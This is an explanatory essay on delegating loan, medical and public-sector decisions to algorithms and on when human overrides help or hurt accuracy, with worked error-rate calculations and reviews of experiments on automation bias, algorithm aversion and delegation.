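# Delegating high-stakes decisions to algorithms, and the human power to override them

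## What it means to delegate a decision and to override it

Banks, welfare offices, hospitals, courts and armed forces let computer systems make decisions that people once made, and they usually give someone the power to set the result aside. Delegation means letting an algorithm make a decision, either outright or unless a person steps in. An override is a person's act of replacing, reversing or stopping the algorithm's decision. The algorithm need not involve artificial intelligence and can be a fixed rule that a clerk could apply by hand. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions use personal data, uses an equally broad definition in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025).

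### One loan, four arrangements

A woman asks a bank to lend her 8,000 euros to replace a car. The bank has her credit score, which ranks her among applicants by how likely she is to fall behind on payments, based on data about earlier borrowers. The bank can use the score in four ways.

A bank can give an algorithm's score to a loan officer as advice, and he decides after weighing it against the applicant's file, her payslips and his own impression. Small banks with few applications tend to work like this, according to *Credit Card Lending*, a handbook from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States. Such a bank has formally delegated nothing, but the advice can still influence the decision. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) found that a recommendation lowered the amount of evidence people wanted before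 saying yes, even though their accuracy stayed the same. If the officer accepts the score mainly because it came from the system, the decision is in effect automated, as the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) points out. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a system that only assists an officer falls under the same directive as one that decides alone.

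The bank can go further and ask the officer only for approval. The system fills in the answer, "decline", and the letter goes out only once he clicks to approve it. But he now starts from the system's answer instead of the file.

Alternatively, the system sends the letters by itself while the officer watches on a screen. He can stop any letter before it goes out, or halt the whole run.

Baum and Laux (2026) rightly argue in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that moving a person from approving decisions to watching them changes the person's role in kind. They compare the approver to a gate, because no decision comes out without him, and the watcher to a switch, because the process continues unless he acts. On an older scale of automation levels, this change falls between the level where the computer acts if the human approves and the next, where the human has a limited time to veto. If the officer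 goes home ill at noon, the afternoon's letters stay in the queue if they need his approval, but all go out if he was only watching.

In the last arrangement, nobody at the bank looks at the application before the refusal arrives, and the applicant can only appeal. Skadden's *EU and UK Drive Consumer Loan Reforms To Boost Protection* (2025) notes that the EU's revised consumer credit directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, gives borrowers a right to human intervention after an automated rejection. In the wording that LawPlayer reproduces, this right includes a clear explanation of the assessment, a chance for the consumer to give her own view, and a review. The customer, rather than the bank, has to suspect an error and have the energy to pursue it.

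Real lenders combine these arrangements. According to the OCC, most large retail credit operations automatically approve applicants with high scores, reject those with low scores, and send borderline cases to an underwriter. Escalation means passing a case from the automated process to a person because it meets a set condition. Two applicants to the same bank may therefore have their cases decided under different arrangements. Baum and Laux make the same point with a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, picks its own route unless the driver changes it, and brakes in an emergency too quickly for anyone to object.

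In the usual terms, a human is "in the loop" when no decision takes effect until a person approves it. This covers two of the four arrangements, advice and approval. A human is "on the loop" when the system acts by itself but a person watches and can stop it. Appeal fits neither term, though the bank will still employ people who set the cut-off score and study the totals. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls this position "over the loop".

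Many writers use these phrases far more loosely. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces "human in the loop" to at least three fields: aviation, where the human prevents accidents; autonomous weapons, where the human authorises grave actions; and machine learning, where the human supplies feedback that trains the model. *Humanwashing* (2026) dismisses a typical definition, under which some human input remains "at some level", as too vague to mean anything in practice. That seems fair, since the definition covers both a worker who labels training pictures and a manager who could in theory overrule a hiring recommendation.

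The stricter definitions remove the vagueness, but they specify only the person's position in the process. An officer who clicks "approve" four hundred times a day is in the loop but may be checking nothing, because attention declines as requests accumulate. Baum and Laux accept this and argue that a well-prepared monitor can protect people better than a perfunctory approver. Monitoring also relies on vigilance, which declines over time, and people who study only totals discover individual harm late. Organisations still seem to be moving towards monitoring. In the interviews behind *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), practitioners agreed almost unanimously that a human in the loop is the current default, and many expected a shift to humans on the loop. One practitioner from the energy industry described training the system, building confidence in it and then gradually releasing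 the human.

### Four kinds of override, and what each takes

A person who disagrees with the system needs authority, information, time, and skill to override it, and freedom from penalty for doing so. How much of each they need depends on the kind of override.

The most common kind of override changes a single decision. Lenders call it a scoring override, and the OCC distinguishes a low-side override (approving someone below the cut-off) from a high-side one (refusing someone above it). To override a score, a loan officer needs explicit permission and a few minutes to review the file. He also needs private information, meaning a fact about the case that the algorithm lacks, such as a new job that has not reached the credit bureau's records. The skill required is mainly the ability to distinguish a sound reason for an exception from a merely persuasive story. His manager must also not penalize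 him for an occasional default, or he will stop overriding the score.

Banks have reason to monitor such discretion. Too many overrides can undo the benefit of the scoring model or conceal illegal discrimination, and they can also be a sign that the model leaves out something important. The OCC suggests comparing borrowers whom officers approved just below the cut-off with those who scored just above it. If the officers have relevant information that the score omits, the first group should repay better. According to the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a system that needs frequent intervention to avoid harm has a design fault, and nobody should put it into production until its makers have dealt with the risks.

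Stopping the system differs from overriding a single decision because it affects every case at once. The EU's AI Act treats the two separately, with one provision in the European Commission's *Article 14* for disregarding or reversing an output and another for a "stop" button that halts the system in a safe state. Suppose the officer notices that every applicant from one postcode has been refused since Tuesday. No single file would have shown him that, so he needs to see results across cases, and he needs enough experience to tell a fault from an odd week. He also needs to act before the next batch of letters leaves. Above all, he needs authority to stop the whole system and protection afterwards, since a halt costs the bank money by the hour and he may be wrong. The EDPS asks for both, in a formal "stop-the-line" power that operators can use without risk of reprisal.

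When a decision can't be paused, as a loan queue can but a spacecraft's descent can't, a person has to override the automation by taking over manually, with little time and a great need for skill. The early American astronauts of Project Mercury pressed for manual controls in a largely automatic capsule and got some of them. Behavioral Scientist's *What to Do When Algorithms Rule* recounts the mixed results. When John Glenn's automatic system began to waste fuel on needless corrections, he switched to manual to save fuel for re-entry, then tried the automatic system again and nudged the capsule straight by eye. Scott Carpenter left both systems running together for ten minutes, ran out of fuel during re-entry and came down 250 miles off target. Both men had the authority and the training, but Carpenter's flight shows that the handover itself can go wrong through confusion about which system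 is in control. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge also warned that automation takes away the routine work that keeps people's skills up, while leaving them to handle the hard moments. Whoever has to take over also needs clear information about the machine's state and assurance that a reasonable decision to take control won't end their career.

Reversal on appeal is the slowest kind of override. The reviewer usually has time, but the applicant goes without the money while she waits. The reviewer must be able to replace the decision, because a power only to confirm that staff followed the procedure would let a wrong decision stand. The reviewer also needs the grounds on which the system decided, enough expertise to question them, and no reason to fear embarrassing the department that made the first decision. The applicant mainly needs an explanation she can respond to and an appeal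 process she can find.

Organisations often give staff the authority to override an algorithm but not the time, training or backing to use it. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support each person got. Client advisers could override the category, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. The EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or even prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

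Information can also fail in a subtler way. Baum and Laux describe a clinician who oversees an early-warning system in intensive care and, after long use, has learned from the system which patients look at risk. She can still overrule it, but her judgement is no longer fully independent, and an override is most useful when the person notices something the system missed.

### Why anyone hands a decision over

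One motive for delegating a decision to an algorithm is accuracy, since in many fields even simple algorithms have predicted outcomes better than experts. Algorithms also save money, because a score costs less than an hour of an officer's time. They can be faster too, and the OCC (1997) listed shorter approval times among the uses of credit scoring. Customers want convenience, and the European Commission observes that borrowers now want a smoother process and often apply online. Managers value consistency, meaning that two applicants with the same file get the same answer whichever officer is on duty. Delegation can also protect officials from blame, because they can say they followed the system when things go wrong.

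These motives discourage overrides. A bank that automated for speed loses some of it each time an officer stops to review a case. An official who wanted protection from blame gives it up when he departs from the recommendation, because he alone is responsible if the system turns out to have been right.

### Trusting too much and trusting too little

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or to miss what the machine fails to flag, when other available information shows that the machine is wrong. A loan officer shows this bias if he follows a system's recommendation to refuse a loan because it misread the applicant's monthly income as 340 euros, when the payslip on his desk shows 3,400. Without the payslip, his refusal would still be a mistake, but not automation bias. The AI Act requires that overseers be able to stay aware of this tendency. *Automation bias in the AI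 Act* criticises how the Act assigns this task, because the Act focuses on the companies that provide the systems and does too little about design and working conditions as causes of the bias.

Algorithm aversion, the opposite error, is rejecting an algorithm that is more accurate than the alternative, typically after seeing it err. The officer sees a borrower with an excellent score stop paying after two months. From then on he relies on his own judgment of applicants, although the people he picks default more often than those he would have picked using the score. One possible explanation, given in Behavioral Scientist, is that people compare the algorithm's accuracy with what they had hoped for and forget to compare it with their own.

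Neither error is easy to recognise from outside. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. The EDPS reasonably cites this figure as a reason to ask how independent their judgement was. But officers who checked every case themselves would also nearly always agree with an accurate tool, so judging their independence also requires knowing how often the tool was wrong and whether the officers noticed.

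### What makes the stakes high

People call a decision high-stakes when a mistake would do great harm, and also when nobody could undo it, but one can be true without the other. Freezing a bank account is severe but reversible, while missing the deadline to buy a particular house may be a modest loss that is final. The Government of Canada considers both when it grades its automated systems. In its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the impact level varies with the duration and reversibility of the decision as well as its context and data, and the level determines which safeguards a department must adopt. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's version of the tool describes the ends of the scale as "reversible and brief" and "irreversible and perpetual".

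The severity of a possible harm mainly affects how much checking is justified, while its irreversibility affects when the checking has to happen. An appeal is a tolerable safeguard for a car loan, because the bank can still lend the money next month. It is a poor safeguard for an arrest, because the police can release a suspect whom a system wrongly identified but cannot undo the arrest. Only an override before the decision takes effect can prevent permanent harm, and the person who could override it may have the least time in these cases.

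To judge a case of delegation, one has to ask who gained from handing the decision over, and whether the people who bore the risk were among them. One also has to ask whether the person in charge could override a single decision or the whole system, or could only act on a complaint afterwards. The remaining questions are what happened when that person stepped in and when nobody did, how the institution designed the override, and what the institution changed afterwards.

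## When overriding an algorithm improves decisions

An override either corrects a wrong decision or spoils a right one. The power to override therefore improves decisions only if the corrections outweigh the damage, and checking this requires counting both. Researchers began with the simpler question of whether an expert could make better decisions than an algorithm, which was then a sum done on paper.

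### Experts against formulas

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, a book about forecasts such as whether a prisoner will offend again on parole or whether an applicant will do well at law school. In clinical prediction, a specialist considers the facts and forms an opinion. In statistical prediction, a fixed rule based on past outcomes for similar people turns the same facts into a forecast. Meehl compared the two methods only on questions with a few possible answers, and only when both used the same information. He thought clinicians were indispensable for open-ended questions. Recht (2025) is right to stress this in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, since many readers thought Meehl wanted to get rid of clinicians altogether.

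The earliest comparison Meehl found came from Illinois in the 1920s. The sociologist Ernest Burgess listed 21 facts about each prisoner, such as his age, his offence and whether he had held a job. He scored each fact 1 if it was favourable and 0 if not, then added up the points. One of the 68 men with at least 16 points committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. Burgess then compared the score with the opinions of two prison psychiatrists on 1,000 men. Among the men expected to keep to their parole, the first psychiatrist was right 85% of the time, the second 80% and the score 86%. Among expected violators, the figures were 30%, 51% and 51%. The psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain", whereas the score always gave a prediction.

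Later comparisons mostly had similar results. Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, pooled 136 studies from psychology and medicine and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. The formula was clearly more accurate in 46% of the studies, the two were about equally accurate in 48%, and the clinicians were clearly more accurate in 6%. Experts often matched the formula but cost more. Clinicians did relatively worse when the evidence included an interview, even though people tend to think a formula can't replace that kind of evidence.

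Recht argues that the formula does better almost by definition, because Meehl judged both sides on their average success. Suppose 100 loan applicants have identical files and 80 of them will repay. Anyone who predicts "will repay" for all of them is right 80 times. An officer who refuses some of them based only on the files will do worse on average. The formula therefore can't do worse than the officer on average, as long as it has the rates right and the next hundred applicants resemble the last. Sometimes they don't, and Recht notes that medical risk scores may stay unchanged for decades although they become ineffective within years.

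### The broken leg

The officer could still beat the formula if he knew something that wasn't in the file. Meehl illustrated this with an example that researchers still use. A professor goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, so a table of his habits predicts that he will go this Friday. But he has just broken his leg, which is too rare an event to be in the table. Anyone who knows about it should predict that he will stay at home.

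A broken leg is unusually powerful private information. Before anyone hears about the leg, the odds are nine to one that the professor will go out. To reverse the forecast, a new fact must be more than nine times as common on Fridays when he stays in as on Fridays when he goes out. A broken leg easily meets that condition, but a cold or a rainy evening probably doesn't. Most of what a loan officer notices about an applicant is, like the cold, relevant but too weak to reverse a good forecast.

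People nevertheless make too many exceptions. *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1989) reported that clinicians who could freely override a formula made more wrong changes than right ones. This happens partly because every case has peculiarities, so anyone looking for a reason to make an exception will find one. People also can't tell from a single case whether they or the algorithm is right. In an example from *Behavioral Scientist*, an algorithm is right 75% of the time and a person 65%. The person knows that he must sometimes be right when the algorithm is wrong, and this could be one of those times. If he could reliably identify those cases, someone could build his method into the algorithm.

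Experience doesn't necessarily fix this, because loan officers only see how the loans they approve turn out. An officer who refuses an applicant with a good score never learns whether she would have repaid, but he is likely to remember approving one with a bad score who did repay. Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, asked people recruited online to make predictions about criminal defendants and loan applicants with the help of a risk score. The score generally made their predictions more accurate. But the participants couldn't judge how accurate they or the score were, and they didn't rely on it more when it performed better. The participants were laypeople, so loan officers and judges may do better, but that would need to be tested.

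Meehl proposed counting how often a clinician is right when he insists that a case is different. If the actuarial table still does better on those cases, we should ignore him, and "always the actuary will have the final word".

### The break-even condition

The calculation uses the algorithm's error rate, *e*; the reviewer's catch rate, *s* (the share of wrong decisions the reviewer overrides); and the reviewer's false-alarm rate, *f* (the share of correct decisions the reviewer overrides). It assumes that each decision has two possible outcomes, such as lend or refuse, so overriding a wrong decision makes it correct and overriding a correct one makes it wrong.

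The algorithm is wrong in a share *e* of cases, and the reviewer repairs *es* of them. It is right in a share 1 − *e*, and he spoils (1 − *e*)*f* of those. His overrides therefore change the number of errors per case by

(1 − *e*)*f* − *es*.

If both kinds of error cost the same, overriding helps only when this figure is negative, which means that

*s*/*f* > (1 − *e*)/*e*.

Suppose an algorithm makes 1,000 decisions and gets 100 of them wrong. A reviewer who catches 60% of the errors and overrides 10% of the correct decisions will fix 60 decisions but spoil 90, raising the error rate from 10% to 13%. If the reviewer still catches 60% of the errors but overrides only 5% of the correct decisions, he spoils 45, and the error rate falls from 10% to 8.5%.

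The required ratio climbs steeply as the algorithm improves:

| Algorithm's error rate | Catch rate ÷ false-alarm rate must exceed | With a 60% catch rate, false alarms must stay below |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 15% |
| 10% | 9 | 6.7% |
| 5% | 19 | 3.2% |
| 2% | 49 | 1.2% |

The nine in the second row is the same as the nine in the professor's odds. A reviewer's objection is evidence that the algorithm is wrong, and it has to outweigh the algorithm's record. At the other extreme, the error rate was close to 100% when the automatic system failed on the last flight of Project Mercury, so almost any trained pilot would have been an improvement. Gordon Cooper lined up the capsule by hand and, according to Behavioral Scientist, landed on target.

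If all errors are equally serious, overrides improve decisions only when more than half of them are correct. The reviewer who raised the error rate to 13% was right in 60 of 150 overrides. An institution can estimate the share of correct overrides from a sample, without knowing the algorithm's overall error rate, if it can later find out what the right decisions were.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, distinguish "corrective" overrides, where the person is right and the algorithm wrong, from "detrimental" ones, where the algorithm is right and the person wrong. If the person never departs from an answer on which both agree, the pair beats the algorithm alone exactly when corrective overrides outnumber detrimental ones. A very accurate algorithm therefore requires a more discerning reviewer. But in an analysis of seven sets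 of clinical cases, Campagner et al. also found what they call a "dominance trap", in which doctors may stop correcting an algorithm that is much better than they are.

The catch rate and the false-alarm rate also change as a reviewer keeps using the algorithm. A reviewer who grows lazy overrides fewer of the algorithm's decisions, right or wrong, so both rates fall. If the reviewer in the example halved both, the error rate would fall from 13% to 11.5%. A reviewer who learns where the algorithm fails can raise the catch rate and lower the false-alarm rate. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance dealt with such changes. They propose starting and withdrawing the assistance at different times for different people, which would separate the effect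 of first seeing the algorithm from that of getting used to it. Without such a design, a trial of a few weeks is weak evidence of how a reviewer will perform in the third year of use.

### When the errors cost different amounts

The two errors rarely cost the same. Let *L* be the cost of a wrong decision that stands, *K* the cost of a right decision that the reviewer spoils, and *r* the cost of reviewing one case, including any delay. Review pays when

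*esL* > (1 − *e*)*fK* + *r*.

Suppose a hospital algorithm chooses which patients can go home and is wrong about 2% of them. Sending a sick patient home is 20 times as bad as keeping a healthy one for an unnecessary night. A doctor reviews 1,000 of these discharges, catching 60% of the mistakes but also holding back 10% of the patients who were fit to leave. She stops 12 of the 20 dangerous discharges and keeps 98 people in unnecessarily. Errors rise from 20 to 106, but the harm, measured in unnecessary nights, falls from 400 to 258. That is a reduction of about a seventh of a night per patient, so her review is worthwhile if the burden of doing it is smaller than that.

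Each kind of decision needs its own version of this calculation. If the same doctor reviews patients the algorithm recommends keeping in hospital, a false alarm becomes the dangerous mistake, because it sends home a patient who needs to stay.

However, a doctor's power to override the algorithm isn't justified just because some mistakes do more harm than others. The hospital could get some of the same benefit by making the algorithm more cautious, so that it sends home only patients with a very low risk. The doctor is worth including if she is better than a stricter cut-off at choosing which patients to keep, and for that she again needs to have or notice information that the algorithm lacks.

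### Reviewing only some cases

A reviewer who adds errors overall can still reduce them in some types of cases. Suppose that of the 1,000 decisions in the earlier example, 800 are easy, with an algorithmic error rate of 5%, and 200 are hard, with an error rate of 30%, so the total is still 100 errors. In both groups, the reviewer catches 60% of errors and overrides 10% of correct decisions, a ratio of 6. To reduce errors, that ratio must exceed 19 in the easy cases but only about 2.3 in the hard ones. Reviewing every case would therefore raise the total to 130 errors, while reviewing only the hard cases would repair 36 errors and create 14, lowering the total to 78.

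An algorithm can learn when to escalate a case to a person. In "learning to defer", developers train the algorithm on past outcomes and on the decisions that people made in the same cases, so it learns where the person tends to go wrong as well as where it does. It then passes a case on only when the person's expected error, plus the cost of consulting them, is lower than its own expected error. It may therefore keep a case in which its prediction is uncertain, such as a blurred X-ray that the radiologist might also misread.

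The method depends on how well the algorithm's stated confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) paired people with AI systems that were each correct 66% of the time but differed in this respect. The better the separation, the more likely the final decisions were to be more accurate than either the person or the AI alone. Campagner and colleagues cite a proof that a rule based only on the overall accuracies of the person and the AI generally can't make the combination better than both. They also cite a result that finding the best possible division of cases between the two is computationally infeasible in general.

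Deferral also misses cases like Meehl's exception. The table of cinema visits still gives the professor a 90% chance of going, because it doesn't include his broken leg, so deferral would never escalate his case. To catch such errors, an institution needs a second way to refer cases to the reviewer that doesn't depend on the algorithm's uncertainty. A bank could let applicants report a job that is too new for the credit bureau's records, and send every such report to an officer. The officer would then focus on facts that the score lacks, rather than on the many files where he would only be second-guessing it.

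### What the experiments found

Most experiments have tested a cruder arrangement, in which a person sees the algorithm's answer to every case and then decides. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 effects from 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences in performance in standard deviations (Hedges' *g*). On average, people with an AI system did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

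When the person alone was better than the AI, the combination on average beat both (*g* = 0.46), and when the AI was better, adding the person reduced accuracy (*g* = −0.54). One of the experiments used the same set-up for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time and the two together 90%. Overriding the AI therefore failed the break-even condition for hotel reviews, adding a net four errors per hundred, and met it for birds, removing a net 17 per hundred. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves, which would explain both results.

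These experiments are now old, and the pattern might have been due to their AI systems or their design. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that the overall loss disappears when only the studies from 2022 and 2023 are counted. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) attributes the pattern to the design. A typical participant made 30 decisions in one session, without practice and without ever learning which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included a condition with such feedback. When participants got both feedback and explanations of the AI's answers, the human and AI together tended to outperform the better of the two alone (*g* = 0.3). When participants got explanations without feedback, the pair clearly did worse than the better of the two (*g* = −0.31). Feedback could plausibly help a reviewer learn to recognise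 a real exception, but the evidence is tentative because the interval around the positive figure includes zero and none of the studies assigned feedback at random.

Newer AI systems have not removed the loss. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the earlier review for generative AI, with 1,955 effects from 420 papers, almost none of which the earlier review had included. People working with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) and again did worse than whichever of the two performed better alone (*g* = −0.35), though only 171 effects allowed the second comparison. Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of a task. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction for the new review, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the exact figures deserve some caution. In medicine, *Human–large language model collaboration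 in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that clinicians with a language model did not always outperform the model alone.

This evidence doesn't settle whether a particular bank or hospital should keep its reviewers, because the pooled studies vary enormously and few participants had the private information that a loan officer can get with a phone call. But unless an institution has evidence about its own overrides, the safer guess is that having people review every case decided by a good algorithm will make decisions less accurate.

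### Individual justice and general rules

Some people would want a person to decide even then. Reuben Binns sets out the argument clearly in *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2022). He uses "individual justice" to mean judging each case on its own merits, without generalising from other cases. An algorithm can't do this, because it treats each person as a member of a group, even if more data lets it use smaller groups. If we owe people individual justice, somebody has to consider each case as a whole and have the authority to respond to reasons that nobody wrote into the system.

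People objected to judging individuals by group statistics before machine learning existed. Recht quotes the psychologist Gordon Allport, who in 1942 rejected the idea that a delinquent from a broken home has an 80% chance of reoffending because 80% of such delinquents do. Allport insisted that the individual will either reoffend or not, and that the causes lie in his own life. A decade later, the epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill answered this kind of objection by arguing that if every patient is unique, doctors have no basis for their judgments either, because their knowledge comes from other patients.

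The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer uses a similar point to defend general rules in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003). One of his examples is a compulsory retirement age for airline pilots, which grounds some pilots who could still fly safely. But a medical test for each pilot would also rest on generalisations, about what a given heart rhythm or reaction time usually means, and would sometimes lead to the wrong decision. Schauer concludes that supposedly individual judgement is mostly unwritten generalisation. A written rule at least lets people know what to expect, and it keeps a decision away from officials who may be worse at making it.

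This objection to Binns works well when the decision is a forecast. To decide whether the woman who wants a car loan will repay, an officer who "considers her as a whole" is still guessing from people he has met before. The objection works less well when the decision concerns what someone deserves or is owed. Suppose she missed three payments while she was in hospital. Even if people with that history default more often, and the score is therefore accurate, she can argue that a fair lender shouldn't hold an illness against her, which default rates can't settle. Individual justice is therefore a better argument for a human decision about a punishment or a disability benefit than about a credit limit. Even in those cases, the person deciding needs time to listen, which an officer with four hundred files a day doesn't have.

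Schauer's defence has a weakness when the rule is a score. A pilot knows the retirement age decades ahead and can argue about it in public, while a borrower may not know what her score is based on. A secret rule may still be applied consistently, but people can't use it to predict how they will be treated.

In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein make another argument against discretion, which is that people who should reach the same decision don't. At an insurance company they studied, executives expected two underwriters pricing the same case to differ by about 10%, but the typical difference was 55%. A customer's premium depended heavily on which underwriter handled her file, and she had no way of knowing it. Green and Chen's experiments found a worse problem than inconsistency, because participants responded to the risk score in racially biased ways. A right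 to individual consideration can easily become an advantage for applicants the officer finds sympathetic.

Consistency is a limited goal, though. An algorithm that misreads every foreign payslip treats everyone who submits one consistently but badly. Differences between two officers' decisions are also not always noise, because one officer may have telephoned the employer and learned about a new job that the other did not know about. An institution can tell noise from differences in information by giving the same complete file to several officers without telling them that others have it. Any remaining disagreement comes from the officers, and it is hard to see how individual justice could require it.

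The two sides come closest to agreeing on the reasons for an override. If illness excuses this woman's missed payments, it should excuse everyone's in the same position, and the bank ought to write the exception into its rule. Schauer would welcome that. But someone first had to recognise the reason in a case the rule's designers hadn't imagined, and Binns seems right that this task falls to a person. That supports a narrow power to override, with written reasons that the institution reviews and, where they hold up, turns into policy. It gives much less support to letting an officer reconsider every file. If he performs like the reviewer who raised errors from 10% to 13%, his discretion adds 30 wrong decisions per thousand, and the applicants who receive them have a claim to individual justice too.

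## Why people delegate: experiments on money, effort and control

A bank can work out whether its loan officers' overrides do more good than harm only if the officers use the credit score. Some people refuse to use an accurate algorithm, while others hand it a decision for reasons unrelated to accuracy, such as saving effort. Psychologists and economists study these choices in experiments that pay participants according to the results of their decisions.

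### Leaving an algorithm after seeing it err

Modern research on algorithm aversion starts with *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In the first experiment, 361 people played admissions officers at a business school. They read facts about real former applicants, such as test scores and work experience, and estimated each one's percentile, a rank from 0 to 100 among classmates. A statistical model made estimates from the same facts. Some participants first did 15 practice cases and, after each one, saw the model's error, their own error, or both. A control group skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether their pay for ten more applicants would depend on their own estimates or the model's. They earned a dollar for each estimate within five percentiles of the truth.

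Participants would have earned an average of $1.78 with the model and $1.38 with their own estimates. Those who had seen the model make mistakes were less likely to choose it, but seeing their own mistakes did not make people less likely to choose their own estimates. Across all five experiments, of the group who saw both sets of errors, 83% saw the model do better, yet that group was still among the least likely to choose it. The effect also appeared when participants ranked US states by airline passengers, although people's errors on that task were almost twice as large as the model's.

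One reason is that people expected far too much of the model. Participants with no practice in the airline task expected it to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, and it got six. But they also expected to get about 17 right themselves, when people managed about two, so disappointment can't be the whole explanation. Participants also believed that people are better than models at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. Someone who believes this can see his own error as a chance to improve, while assuming the model will keep making the same mistakes. The belief was wrong in the admissions task, where people's average error was about 27 percentiles in both the practice and paid rounds.

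### Permission to adjust

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), tested whether people dislike algorithms partly because they can't step in when a forecast looks wrong. In the laboratory, 288 participants estimated the percentiles of 20 school students on a maths test. They could earn $5 if their average error was at most five percentiles, and a dollar less for each further five. Before starting, they chose between their own judgment and a statistical model that they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. The researchers varied how much those who chose the model could change its forecasts. Two online experiments repeated the test for smaller sums.

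| Task | Chose the model when they could not change it | Chose the model when they could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Maths scores, laboratory | 32% | 76% (each forecast by up to 10 percentiles); 73% (10 of the 20 forecasts by any amount) |
| Airline passengers, online | 47% | 75% (each forecast by up to 5 ranks); 77% (10 of the 20 forecasts by any amount) |
| Maths scores, online | 47% | 71% (up to 10 percentiles); 71% (up to 5); 68% (up to 2) |

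The last row is the most surprising. Almost as many people chose to use the algorithm when they could move its forecasts by two percentiles as when they could move them by ten. The published version of *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* interprets this as a desire for some control over the result, not for greater control.

Getting more people to use the model didn't always improve forecasts. In the airline task, participants who could change ten forecasts by any amount did no better overall than those who could change none, although far more of them had chosen the model. Some made large changes that worsened the model's forecasts. Small, capped adjustments reduced accuracy less, and people rarely used their full allowance.

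In a further experiment, the researchers assigned people a method for ten forecasts and then let them choose one for the next ten. In the first ten, people who had to use the model's forecasts unchanged made smaller errors than people who could change them freely. But the freedom to make changes made people more willing to rely on the model entirely in the next ten, which 30% of them chose to do, compared with 12% of those who had not been able to make changes.

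### When people prefer the algorithm

In 2019, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported the opposite tendency, which they called algorithm appreciation. People in their studies gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from other people.

The two findings conflict less than their names suggest. Someone who receives advice still makes the decision, whereas participants in the 2015 experiments had to give up all say in the result. When Dietvorst and colleagues showed people the model's maths forecasts and let them use these as they liked, their answers were on average about 8 percentiles from the model's, compared with about 19 for people who answered without seeing the forecasts. Experience also matters, since participants in the 2015 experiments who had not yet seen the model err were more confident in it than in the human forecaster.

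In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) review later work and attribute much of the remaining disagreement to the nature of the task. People rely less on algorithms for tasks they consider subjective than for those they consider objective. They also resist medical AI, partly because they fear it will overlook their unique circumstances. The distinction between subjective and objective tasks doesn't always predict what people will accept, because they can disagree about which kind a task is. A bank may treat a loan decision as an objective forecast of repayment, while the applicant feels that the bank is judging her character.

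### Money and deniability

People may also delegate because a machine can earn them money in ways they would be ashamed to use themselves. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues studied this with a game in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025). Participants watched ten rolls of a die on a screen and received one cent for every point they reported, whatever the die had shown. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported a six every time earned 60.

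The researchers randomly assigned 597 people either to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a simple program in one of three ways.

| Who or what reported | How a participant could cheat | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Enter a false number | About 95% |
| A program that followed rules | Write a rule such as "if the die shows 1, report 6" | About 75% |
| A program that learned from examples | Choose example data with inflated reports | About 50% |
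| A program that pursued a goal | Turn a dial from "maximize accuracy" towards "maximize profit" | About 15% |

Köbis and colleagues attribute the differences to the discomfort of looking dishonest to oneself or to others. People who turn a dial towards profit don't have to spell out the lie, as they would when writing a rule, so they can tell themselves that they never asked the program to lie.

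The results broadly fit this account, but not entirely. A false rule is as explicit as a false report, yet honesty fell by about 20 percentage points when people wrote rules, which the researchers had not expected. Participants' answers about their moral emotions also showed no clear pattern. The 15% figure depends on a strict definition of honesty, because only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest and a participant who stopped one notch short of full accuracy counted as a partial cheat. But the main result held when the researchers analysed the reported numbers instead of these categories.

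A second experiment, with 801 people, made delegation optional. The researchers predicted that more people would delegate if they could give vague instructions, but about half delegated however they had to give instructions. Moral discomfort therefore seems to be a better explanation of what people ask a machine to do than of why they delegate to one.

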